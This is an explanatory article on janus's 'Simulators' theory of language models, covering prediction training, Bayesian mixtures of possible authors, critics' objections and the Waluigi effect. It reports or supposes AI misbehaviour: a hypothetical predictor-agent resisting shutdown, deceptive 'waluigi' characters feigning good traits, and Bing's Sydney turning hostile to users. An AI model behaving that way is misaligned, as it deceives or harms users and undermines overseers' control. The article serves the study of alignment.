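# Simulator theory: janus's account of language models as simulators of characters

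## What janus claimed: the model is the simulator, the characters are simulacra

Simulator theory is an account of what a large language model is and how it relates to the characters in its text. The pseudonymous researcher janus presented it in the essay "Simulators", published in September 2022. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best seen as a general rule, comparable to a law of physics, and that the people, machines and conversations in its output develop under that rule. Janus called the model the simulator and the things in its output simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

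Readers have since taken the theory to make several different claims. One is that prediction training rewards a model for matching the text it learns from. Another is that the network runs something like a simulation internally. A third is that chat assistants such as ChatGPT are still simulated characters after further training. The essay is mostly about what training rewards.

Janus worked at the time for Conjecture, a start-up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, from the same month, mentions Janus's hobby of getting OpenAI's model GPT-3 to do interesting things, which it calls "suspiciously similar to their work". By some accounts, two people who write together share the name. It first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of the research group EleutherAI, according to *Janus*, a wiki entry. In *preface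 to simulacra and simulators*, the introduction to a printed collection of the posts, a former housemate describes the hundreds of hours Janus spent with GPT-3. Those hours led to Loom, a program that produces several continuations of a text at once and lets the user choose which one to follow.

### A predictor run in a loop

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The relevant version here is the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text.

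Researchers call such training self-supervised learning. It needs no labelled answers, because every text supplies its own. Janus's example is the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises. The model must predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on to "question". For each exercise, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

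Generating text from a predictor requires sampling from it. Suppose the prompt is "The answer is", and the model gives "a" a probability of 20%, "not" 12%, and divides the rest among thousands of other tokens. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "a", adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again to get new probabilities. The next token might be "question" or "simple", and the choice changes all the predictions that follow. The resulting text is called a rollout. The loop can run indefinitely because each added token creates a new prompt.

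People use "GPT" both for the fixed function from a prompt to probabilities and for the process of running that function in a loop. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a set of theoretical notes from March 2023, calls the first Static GPT and the second Dynamic GPT. A single pass through the network can do only a bounded amount of computation, but the loop can do far more because it can write down intermediate results and read them back. The network can process only a limited stretch of text at a time, so the oldest tokens drop out as new ones are added.

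### Why a base model fits none of the older categories

Alignment writers had sorted hypothetical AI systems into types well before GPT-3. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described oracles, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range aims. This is close to what janus and most others call an agent, a system that chooses its actions to advance a goal.

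This sense of "tool" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the user but does not drive the car (*Tool AI*). Karnofsky adds that the software has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

GPT-3 could behave like any of these types. That is little help in classifying it, because Bostrom had already observed that each type could more or less emulate the others. Janus therefore compared what each type is optimised for with what GPT-3's training optimised.

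An oracle should give true answers, but prediction training rewards realistic continuations. A realistic continuation of a question may be a common mistake, a second question, or a scene in which nobody replies. Janus quotes a user who got the right answer out of GPT-3 after telling it to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. Scott Alexander, in a later post on Astral Codex Ten, explains why this can work: given the plain prompt, the model continues a text about a question, while given the other, it continues a text in which a very clever AI answers the question. Janus concluded that researchers who test a base model as if it were an oracle will tend to underestimate it, because they measure its response to only one of a vast number of possible prompts.

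For much the same reason, a base model is neither a genie nor a tool. A genie follows instructions, but following instructions is only one of many patterns in human writing, and a base model will often continue a command in some other way. Alexander gives an example in which GPT-3 responds badly to a direct request for a poem about trees. A tool serves a particular task, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text in general.

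Janus spent longer on the idea that the model is an agent, because GPT-3 can plainly produce goal-directed behaviour. A character in a rollout may plan, argue and persuade. But the same network will continue the text for that character's enemy, or for both in one scene, and the character disappears when the scene changes. Janus also looked at the training text. People rarely act optimally for their goals, different writers want incompatible things, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are nobody's action. When the next token is uncertain, the loss rewards spreading probability over the possibilities, whereas a system that maximises some utility has no reason to become more random when it is unsure. A single goal is therefore a poor summary of what the model has learned to predict.

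The network might still be an agent with one odd goal. The essayist Gwern Branwen had said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Others suggested that it wants to predict well. Janus replied that such an agent should steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself, and resist a shutdown that would end its predicting. Prediction training rewards none of this. During training, the network outputs a set of probabilities, which the training program compares with the next token of an existing text. The program doesn't sample a token from those probabilities and score its effects.

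Janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns by producing samples that a second network is trained to detect as fakes. One such generator of anime pictures always drew poses that hide the hands, because hands are hard to draw. A language model in prediction training has no such control over what it is tested on. Alexander gives the example of a person who has to predict the text of an old manuscript and phones a librarian in Oxford to ask what is in it. GPT doesn't consider options of this kind.

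This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about what a trained network contains. A network might acquire preferences that its training did not call for, which alignment researchers call a failure of inner alignment. For this reason, janus restricted the claim to models without that failure. The essay's footnotes also include a small exception. While processing one token, a network of GPT's design computes things that help it predict later tokens in the same text, so training does shape it to look ahead. During training, though, it cannot change what those tokens will be.

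### The simulation objective and the comparison with physics

Janus based the new category on the training objective. The loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives each word 50% averages 0.69. One that gives "yes" 99% and "no" 1% averages 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the next word is "no".

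Training applies this rule to one prediction at a time, so a model scores best when its probabilities equal those of the process that produced the data. The closer it comes to that, the harder it is to tell its rollouts from real samples. Janus called this the simulation objective. In the strict sense, a simulator is a model trained this way, considered as the rule that governs how a text moves from one state to the next.

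Janus based the idea on an analogy with physics. Physicists observe situations and what follows them, then look for a law that covers them all. With unlimited observations of every possible situation, they could count outcomes instead, but a law records the same regularities far more compactly. They can also apply it to situations nobody has observed. Janus thought that prediction training pushes a model towards the corresponding law of text. In the analogy, the prompt is the starting state, each new token is one time step, and a character in the text relates to the model as a living thing relates to the laws of physics.

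Laws have different properties from the things that obey them, which janus illustrated with a school test. The same laws of physics govern a student who gets a question right and one who gets it wrong, so knowing the material is a property of the students, not the laws. Similarly, "GPT-3 cannot sort a list" may be true for one prompt and false for another. janus had found that GPT-3 sorted lists much better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of a Python sorting command.

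This account makes it easier to answer whether GPT is an agent, because we can ask the question separately about the network and about a character. The philosopher David Chalmers had already compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Janus warned against taking the comparison with physics too far. Unlike the laws of physics, GPT-3's parameters store a great deal of knowledge about the world, so what a simulacrum can do depends on the network as well as the prompt. The comparison also doesn't require anything inside the network to resemble a physical simulation, though the word "simulator" led many readers to think it did.

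### Which agents a predictor can simulate

Janus gave one consequence a name, the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to a ceiling set by the model's own power. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that an agent of any ability could in principle have any aim. This is the older orthogonality thesis, which janus took over from earlier alignment work.
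2. An observer can in principle predict what an agent will do.
3. Sampling from such predictions, step after step, produces a process that behaves as the agent would. Janus treats this as part of what simulation means.
4. The model is a predictor through and through, with no competing aim of its own.

If all four premises hold, we can't infer a goal of the model from the goals of the agents it simulates, and a better predictor need not produce better agents. A strong model can continue a fool's speech, and it can write an ambitious villain's downfall as readily as his triumph. The thesis is only about what is possible. Which agents appear, and how often, depends on the training text and the prompt. The argument fails for a network that violates the fourth premise.

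Janus argued that a model trained on the writing of very many people is not limited to their level of ability. The term "behaviour cloning", in which a machine learns a skill by copying a demonstrator, assumes such a limit. Words combine into far more meanings than any collection of texts contains, and most prompts that lead to coherent output do not occur in the training data. To predict well across all of them, a model has to learn the regularities that connect situations with outcomes, and these can take it beyond any single author. The essay's counterexample is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model which, as janus describes it, learned from random trajectories and could then match the best results in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded attempts without making new ones.

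One successful system refutes a strict rule that the copy can never beat its demonstrators, but it doesn't show how much better a text predictor can be in practice than the people who wrote its training text. The simulation objective is itself an obstacle, because the accurate continuation of a prompt that looks like ordinary human work is more ordinary human work, mistakes included. To get anything better, the user needs a prompt whose most likely continuation is better, and janus conceded that extracting what a model has learned may not be easy. *preface to simulacra and simulators* recalls that it was indeed hard to write documents that would lead a base model to predict, say, bug-free code. Its author and others in janus's house later tried to predict share prices with the base version of GPT-4, and failed.

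### Superposition as a weighted mixture

A prompt seldom settles who is writing. Janus spoke of the layers of intention in a text as existing in "superpositions", a word from quantum physics for a state that combines several definite ones. An earlier version of the preface, *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, puts the idea as a weighted combination of many processes that might be producing the text. In symbols:

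P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | process, prompt) × P(process | prompt)

The sum is over all the processes under consideration. For each process, the first factor is the probability that it would produce the token, and the second is the probability that this process is the one at work, given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to how common the process is multiplied by how likely it was to produce the prompt.

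Take the prompt "The lighthouse has stood empty since 1911." A guidebook might contain the sentence, and so might a ghost story. Suppose that guidebooks are four times as common in the training text, but that a ghost story is four times as likely to contain this sentence. The two cancel, and each kind of author gets a weight of one half. If the ghost story would go on with "Yet" 30% of the time and the guidebook 5% of the time, the mixture gives

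P("Yet" | prompt) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

Suppose the program now samples "Yet". That word is six times as likely in the ghost story as in the guidebook, so the ghost story's weight rises from 50% to about 86%. Another word ten times as likely in the ghost story would raise it to 98%. If the program had drawn "Visitors" first, the guidebook might have taken over in the same way. The program draws each word at random, but that word then serves as evidence for all later predictions, so a rollout can settle into one kind of text even though the prompt allowed two.

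The formula formalizes what the essay described informally. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* added it to simulator theory six months after the essay, and clarified that each process in the sum is a source of whole texts and may contain several simulacra or none. For example, a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero comes from one process that contains two characters.

Before janus's essay, Xie, Liang and colleagues used the same equation, with an integral instead of a sum, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to explain how GPT-3 infers a task from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The researchers generated each artificial document by randomly choosing a hidden "concept", which governed a simple random process that produced the tokens. Networks of two different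 designs, trained only to predict these documents, learned to infer tasks from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. The researchers also proved that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the weights of the other concepts shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, even though a string of examples looks unlike any training document.

This shows that prediction training can produce behaviour that matches the formula when the data come from hidden processes. Xie and colleagues knew the processes because they had built them into the data, but nobody has a list of the processes behind the text on the internet. A later theoretical paper, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), also writes next-token prediction as a sum over hidden concepts, and simplifies it by assuming that the next token depends on the prompt only through the concept.

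Choosing the processes is a serious difficulty for real text, as *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* acknowledges, because some version of the formula holds for any language model. The sum can contain a single process, the model itself, with a weight of one. It can also contain a separate process for every possible text, each of which prints only that text. Suppose a model continues a story about a hundred coin tosses, usually with sequences that look fair but occasionally with a suspiciously lopsided one. A reader can describe this as a mixture of a fair coin and two biased ones, or as one strange coin that behaves unfairly about a tenth of the time, and the token probabilities are the same either way. The notes consider a practical answer, which is to prefer the division that helps people predict the output. For Caesar and Cicero, that would mean consulting historians of the late Roman Republic.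 The notes also express hope for a more objective criterion, borrowed from quantum mechanics, but do not supply one. The formula is therefore a sound way to reason about a prompt once somebody has named the plausible authors, but it cannot show that the network represents those authors separately.

### The limits janus stated

The essay is about base models, and janus listed several questions that it does not answer. A prompt leaves out most of what caused the next word to be written. For example, a page of a diary does not determine the diarist's childhood, so a model that continues it has to work with a partial state and fill in details as needed. Training data are also a limited sample. Many different "laws" could fit them equally well and still give different predictions for new kinds of prompts, so we can't tell from a good training score which laws a model has learned. Janus also asked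 what would happen if all the training text came from a single reward-maximising agent, and whether a simulator of such text would still differ from the agent in any way that matters.

The largest gap concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Janus had argued that GPT has no incentive to care about consequences, partly because training doesn't sample and score its own output. RLHF does both, so that premise no longer holds. Janus listed RLHF among the methods that might pull a model away from the simulation objective, but left open how far.

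## Objections to the idea, and the replies

Critics of janus's "Simulators" include Oliver Habryka, Alex Turner, Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt. A user called violet hour listed these critics on the Effective Altruism Forum nearly two years after the essay was published, in reply to a writer who said they had yet to see anyone disagree with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jan Kulveit raised related points in 2023. Several of these critics agree with janus that the older categories fit base models badly. They object mainly to the word "simulator" and to what it leads people to expect.

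### One simulation or many possible authors

In February 2023 Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* that people should drop the word "simulator" and ask what the model would predict. His example is a prompt that starts a new document with a New York dateline and the words "After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". The text is more likely to come from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, even though it looks like a news report about the American senator. After a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI's model code-davinci-002 assigned about 90% probability to The Onion as the source.

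Even when the text so far shows which newspaper an article comes from, it doesn't show which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when. To keep its loss low, a language model has to spread its probability over the words that all the plausible writers might choose. Anyone who imagines the model simulating one particular writer in one particular scene will therefore expect the wrong probabilities.

A defender of the theory replied in the comments that they had always thought of a simulation as a distribution over possible worlds, which is the same weighted mixture, and that it narrows as the prompt supplies more information. Greenblatt accepted this as the correct reading of the essay and apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point", though he still thought it a strange use of the word. Another commenter argued that the word "predictor" blurs the line between the model and its characters,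 which leads to confused questions about whether GPT "just wants" to minimise its loss.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues chose the term "predictor" for *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). One of them commented on Greenblatt's post that they had done so for reasons like Greenblatt's, but called the disagreement with janus terminological. The paper also gives a practical reason to keep the distribution in mind. Someone who wants an unusually good answer from a predictor has to describe circumstances in which such an answer would appear, and the better the answer, the less likely those circumstances are. The paper counts this as an added risk, because a malign AI might be a plausible source of a very impressive text.

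Greenblatt also doubted that the comparison with physics is very informative. In physics, the present state of a system is enough to work out what happens next, without its history. A language model's "state" is the whole text so far, which includes the history, and we can describe any random process this way if we include its entire past in the state. A commenter who had defended the comparison mostly agreed and added that any interesting structure must come from the text that the model learned to imitate.

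### Good predictors can be bad generators

Greenblatt showed that a model can predict text very well and still generate text that nobody would write. The example is an ordinary language model with an extra token that never occurs in the training text. At each step until this token appears, the model gives it a probability of 1% and scales every other probability down to 99% of its original value. If the token appears, the model repeats it forever.

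The change hardly affects the loss. Real text never contains the new token, so the only cost comes from the scaling:

extra loss per token = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats

(A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) The effect on rollouts is much larger. The chance that the token turns up somewhere in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996.

The chance that a rollout contains a bad token is already about even after 69 tokens. This is compatible with a small increase in loss because the loss is an average per token, whereas one bad token can ruin a whole rollout. Over 1,000 tokens, the extra loss adds up to about 10 nats, so the altered model gives any real text of that length roughly 1/23,000 of the probability that the original model gave it.

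A perfect predictor doesn't have this problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model's probabilities match the data's at every step, the products match too, and a token that never occurs gets a probability of zero. The longer the text, the smaller an imperfect model's errors at each step have to be. Even at a probability of one in 100,000 per step, the stray token would appear in about 1% of 1,000-token rollouts.

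Greenblatt also describes a case in which the loss doesn't rise at all. In this case, every training document begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute from the original but practically impossible to reverse. A model reading a real document can check that the hash matches the tokens after it. When the same model generates a document, it has to write the hash first, and then it can't find 30 tokens that match. The model could contain a rule that detects the mismatch and then makes it behave in any way at all. Training would never penalise this rule, because the hash matches in every real document.

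Janus claimed that prediction training directly rewards a model for producing rollouts indistinguishable from training samples. Greenblatt's examples show that this claim is guaranteed to hold only for perfect prediction, which no real model achieves. The examples are artificial, however, and don't show that ordinary training produces models like the ones they describe. As practical evidence, he noted that language models often fall into repetitive loops when generating long texts, but he wasn't sure his explanation was right.

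### What the training data contain

Barnes, who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, had already published a list of misunderstandings that she linked to the simulator idea, though she wasn't confident the essay had caused them. She thought people should ask what is in the training data and worry less about whether the model simulates the world accurately.

Some people told janus that a perfect language model would make hacking unnecessary, because a user could prompt it with a terminal session on the target computer and read the secrets from the output. But training rewards the model for predicting what would follow if the prompt appeared in its data, and that may differ from what the real computer would print. Similarly, if a prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the most likely continuation may be an invented result.

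In another of Barnes's examples, the prompt announces a blog post about language models, gives only the title, "The Future Of NLP", and then asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model confidently summarizes the missing post. Barnes suspects that this happens partly because many training documents discuss things the model can't see, such as text that was inside an image or that a program had stripped out. One supporter of the simulator idea thought no training could fix this, because the model simulates somebody browsing a page whether or not the text is there. Barnes disagreed. She argued that copying a quotation from the prompt and inventing one are quite different computations, and she expected researchers to be able to tell them apart.

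*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* supports Barnes with a test in which ChatGPT was asked to review nonexistent films in the style of famously truthful characters, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. A truthful character ought to admit that he has never heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote the reviews. We would expect this from the training data, because people rarely ask online about films that don't exist, and people who haven't seen a film rarely reply.

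Commenters answered that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film is real. One of them conceded that nearly every case can be reinterpreted this way, which makes it a weak defence. It can explain the review afterwards, but we could not have used it to predict whether we would get a review or an admission of ignorance. The mixture formula handles this case better if we remember that its "processes" are sources of whole texts. The relevant source is a website full of reviews, and Spock is only a character in one of them.

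### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, argued in 2023 that GPTs are predictors, not imitators. He wanted to correct the belief that a model trained on human text can become no more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list could easily choose the primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to find the primes, which for large enough numbers no known method can do practically on ordinary computers. Ordinary writing can pose the same kind of problem. A person can make up the nonsense word "mongo" without effort, but a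 predictor would have to know that person extremely well to predict it. Scientific papers also report results that the researchers couldn't have predicted before doing the experiment.

Yudkowsky and janus agree that a system's ability isn't capped at the level of the people it predicts. In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), janus had called a system that can predict everything "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". But we can infer little about how well a particular model does a task from the fact that the task has no upper limit. One commenter compared prediction to playing rock-paper-scissors when you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that, and it would be odd to call it impressive because a perfect player would be.

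The same commenter asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or *by* predicting what a person would write. The loss can't settle this question. To test it, we could ask a model to forecast a news event directly, and then to continue the text of somebody reasoning about the event step by step. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects. Simulator theory is most useful where the second method does better, because the choice of simulated author then affects how well the model thinks.

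### Model output as training data

Janus argues that GPT has no incentive to make text more predictable, because its training text already exists. Kulveit, another alignment researcher, pointed out in 2023 that this is true only within a single training run.

A model can change what its successor is trained to predict, because people publish what models write. Suppose some computation inside ChatGPT produces an unusually good explanation of a mathematical formula. Many people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and a company uses those pages to train its next model. If the next model happens to develop the same computation, that computation will predict those pages well, and training will strengthen it.

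Kulveit described this in terms of active inference, a theory from neuroscience that a brain reduces its prediction errors both by improving its picture of the world and by acting to make the world fit that picture. A pure simulator does only the first. Kulveit thinks that a simulator whose outputs return as inputs will tend to do both. This feedback loop is slow while companies train new models only occasionally and on old data, but continual training or live access to the internet would speed it up. He was confident that models already affect the world through their text, and moderately confident that the loop would close. He also thought that models would then become more self-aware and make the world more like what they believe, but he labelled this view speculative.

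Kulveit and janus can both be right. The training program never scores the consequences of an output, so it doesn't reward a model for planning to influence its successors. In Kulveit's account, the influence comes from selection over several generations of models, and he stresses that it needs no goals or intentions. His argument does limit what we can conclude from janus's, because a model with no incentive to steer its training data may still affect later training data. Kulveit offered no measurements, and the size of the effect would depend on how much model-written text companies keep and how far it differs from what people would have written.

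### Description and mechanism

In the LessWrong forum's review of its posts from 2022, Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that the essay's core thesis was wrong. He took a simulator to be something that learns how one state of a system leads to the next and predicts the system by applying that rule repeatedly. He doubted that GPT-4 works this way when given an arithmetic problem or a hard question about geography. He thought it probably just solves the problem, without simulating the mind of whoever wrote it down.

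He compared the model to an actor. An actor playing a historical figure thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may use modern knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the character could have solved it. Little of this resembles simulating the character. Habryka added that language models draw on more knowledge than any living person has, so no real author could have written some of their output.

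Several people replied that Habryka had attributed to janus a claim about mechanism that the essay doesn't make. They read the essay as saying that the simulation is the growing text, and that the network supplies the rule for each step, however it works internally. Zack M. Davis agreed with Habryka that models probably don't work by running a simulation forward, and conceded that janus could perhaps have picked a better word. But he still thought the essay had captured the most surprising development in AI of the past few years.

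Habryka then asked what this weaker claim predicts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, also looks ahead move by move, and calling it a simulator doesn't help predict its next move. The best answer he received was that you can't give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen and have it continue as Carlsen would. AlphaZero plays to win from any position, while a model trained to predict games would imitate the player. So the description does rule something out, even if it doesn't describe how the network works internally.

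Another participant turned the description into a rule of thumb for base models, which was to work out what kind of source most likely produced the prompt and then predict what that source would write next. The rule fails for some texts, such as the list of primes. Habryka thought the rule mostly restated the training task, but he accepted that this participant had not drawn the false conclusions he was worried about. The two also agreed that LessWrong's page on simulator theory overstated the case by describing what models learn from text as "the mechanics underlying our world".

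Turner, another alignment researcher, complained that talk of simulacra gives people a false sense of understanding. Saying that GPT-4 wrote a sentence because it was simulating a person who would write that sentence explains very little. He also cited experiments in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that "B is A". He argued that intelligent beings inside the model would have remembered the reverse. This argument is weaker than his first. Janus didn't claim that such beings exist, and one reply noted that people who learn a foreign word often find it easier to recall in one direction than the other. Turner did credit the essay with noticing how wrong earlier speculation about oracles and agents had been.

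The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had worked with GPT models for years, defended the essay. It had seemed obvious on a first reading, but nostalgebraist later found the word "simulator" useful for answering many different mistaken claims about GPT. Instead of rebutting each one separately, nostalgebraist could point out that the speaker wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator. People readily agreed but then went back to describing GPT as a single creature with its own opinions, which puzzled nostalgebraist.

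In a self-review of the essay, janus similarly wrote that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that those who found it controversial had mostly misread it. Janus admitted that these readers had sometimes correctly guessed other things janus believed. Janus also listed remaining work, including a more precise version of the comparison with physics and an account of how deception might arise in a simulator.

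The forum writer who prompted violet hour's list had a more fanciful misreading, that a hidden creature sits behind the model's characters and nobody can know whether it is in agony or ecstasy. In reply, violet hour pointed out that janus had been looking for a word for something that plays roles with nobody behind them.

### A false prediction: simulators cannot exceed humans

Habryka listed several false or unwarranted predictions he had heard from people who cited the essay. Some said a base model could not be aware of its situation. Others thought larger models would only be more faithful simulations, and therefore safe. Still others thought language models could not become superhuman at various tasks because they merely simulate human thinking.

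The last prediction has failed. Habryka noted that people had made it even about tasks on which language models have since become superhuman. Someone replying to Turner's review gave next-token prediction as an example, calling models "wildly superhuman" at it. Being better than people at some tasks refutes the general argument that a system built on human text must stay within human ability, though it doesn't show how far prediction training can take a model at other tasks.

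Janus explicitly rejected the idea that a model can be no better than the best demonstrator in its training data. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described how a model could exceed that limit. If the training data always lists the winner of a chess game before the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when the prompt lists its side as the winner. Another commenter doubted that a model trained on human games would actually become that good.

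### Simulator, agent and tool as ideal types

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed keeping the word "simulator" without claiming that a model is only a simulator. Their series of posts, *Simulators vs Agents*, treats agent, tool and simulator as idealised types. Real systems combine these types in proportions that depend on their training.

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* defines each of its three types by the most compact way to describe it: an agent by the outcomes it brings about, a tool by what it allows its user to do, and a simulator by the patterns of the system it models. The paper accepts that humans are impure agents by this definition, because we can't reduce everything people do to its consequences.

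One reader objected to the "vs" in the series title, because a base model simulates people and people are agents. The reply was that a system can indeed be both a simulator and an agent, but something that acts like an agent needn't be simulating one. For example, developers could train one chess network to imitate grandmasters and use reinforcement learning to train another to win. Both would appear to pursue victory, but in a position where a grandmaster would probably blunder, the imitator would tend to blunder too, while the other program would look for the best move.

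The types can overlap in layers, as when a model with no goal of its own produces a character who has one. They can also become entangled, as when fine-tuning makes the model itself favour certain kinds of output. Recognising these combinations allows for the effects of further training, but it also makes the theory easier to protect from contrary evidence. Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) discuss this danger in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*. They compare bad repairs to the extra circles that astronomers once added to their models to keep the Earth at the centre of the heavens, and argue that a good repair leads to new, testable predictions.

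Petillo and colleagues predict that AI built on language models is less likely to pursue an alien goal single-mindedly than agent-based theories suggest, and that misuse and poor steering may be bigger problems than people had imagined. They expect this to change if new training methods produce more agent-like systems. They offer no smaller predictions that researchers could check now, and call for further research.

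## The Waluigi effect and cyborgism

If a prompt leaves open who is speaking, one of the possible speakers may be unpleasant. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) uses simulator theory to argue that this is a serious problem for chatbots. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful double of the hero Luigi. Nardo calls a simulated character a luigi if it really has the trait the developers want, and a waluigi if it has the opposite trait and may be pretending to have the wanted one.

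Nardo made three claims, which need different evidence:

- Training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit.
- Conversations tend to collapse into the opposite character and stay there.
- RLHF does not remove this character and may even favour it.

### Why a trait might bring its opposite closer

Nardo's example is Bob, a chatbot character who keeps saying that he hates croissants. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that forbids them. A good model of human writing should give that reading some weight too. Outside fiction, rules also tend to appear near the behaviour they forbid. If a forum bans talk of pink elephants, people there have probably been talking about them.

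Telling the model that Bob is sincere doesn't prove he is, because the assurance is also text that a story's author could have made up. Extravagant praise can even backfire, because a character described as having an IQ of 9,000 probably comes from bad science fiction, where supposed geniuses often make stupid mistakes.

Nardo also argued that once a character has been specified, its opposite takes little extra information to specify. We can describe a character as a list of traits, each with a sign and a strength, such as "polite, +0.8" and "racist, −0.7". Nearly all the information is in the traits, and very little is in the signs. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a character, which is enough to pick one out of about a million. Specifying the opposite character from scratch would also take about 20 bits, but once training has supplied the traits, one more bit might be enough to reverse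 the signs. The argument is weak for simple traits, because a base model already represents both "kind" and "unkind", so training it to be kind doesn't make unkindness any easier to specify.

Finally, stories have villains, and a reader can often guess the villain's traits by inverting the hero's. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love their dogs, while Cruella de Vil wants them for their fur. But Cruella is a separate character, and Anita doesn't turn into her. This convention is a reason to expect a villain somewhere in the text, but not to expect the assistant to become one.

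Nardo did not compare models before and after training. Commenters on Nardo's post pointed out that fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT harder to push into bad behaviour. They also noted that more capable models respond better to strange prompts of every kind, which could look like a Waluigi effect. One suggested that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test base and fine-tuned models blind. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Some people have since interpreted this as support for Nardo.

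### Sydney and the collapse argument

Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, and users soon discovered that its internal name was Sydney. They published conversations in which it became rude or hostile. One began with a question about showings of the new *Avatar* film, which Sydney insisted had not come out yet. Nardo observed that in the published examples Sydney switched from polite to rude but never back.

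One possible explanation is the waluigi hypothesis. A rude character is sometimes polite, so one polite reply does not rule it out. But one rude reply rules out a polite character, because that character is always polite. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will end with a waluigi, and called waluigis "attractor states" of the model.

We can test this with the mixture formula. Suppose the hidden bad character starts with a probability of 0.1 and misbehaves in 10% of its replies, while the good character never does. For the first reply,

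P(slip) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

P(bad | slip) = 1

P(bad | good reply) = (0.1 × 0.9) / 0.99 ≈ 0.091

The average probability of the bad character after the reply is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.1,

which is exactly where it started. Nardo was right that a slip is irreversible here, because no later reply can bring back a character with a probability of zero. But each good reply makes the next slip a little less likely. After 20 good replies, the bad character's probability is about 1.3%, and after 50 it is below 0.1%. However long the conversations run, only 10% of them ever collapse. The table compares this with a model that learns nothing from good replies, so that the chance of a first slip stays at 1%.

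| Number of replies | Collapsed, ideal Bayesian predictor | Collapsed, chance of a slip fixed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 99.3% |

Commenters raised this objection soon after Nardo published the post. One noted that collapse is not certain even if it is possible at every step, because it becomes less likely as good behaviour accumulates. Another gave a similar example in which the two characters start out equally likely and half of all conversations collapse. Nardo replied that they might be right about the mathematics.

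The claim can hold only if the model loses or neglects the evidence of good behaviour. Several commenters suggested that it loses this evidence when the oldest tokens drop out of its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once.

If the window holds 20 replies, the bad character's probability can never fall below 1.3%, so a slip will eventually come, after about 750 more replies on average. Even then the collapse isn't permanent. A character who misbehaves in only 10% of replies will produce 20 good ones in a row after about 72 replies on average, and by then the last slip has left the window. For the collapse to last, the bad character also has to keep misbehaving once exposed, which one commenter assumed it would.

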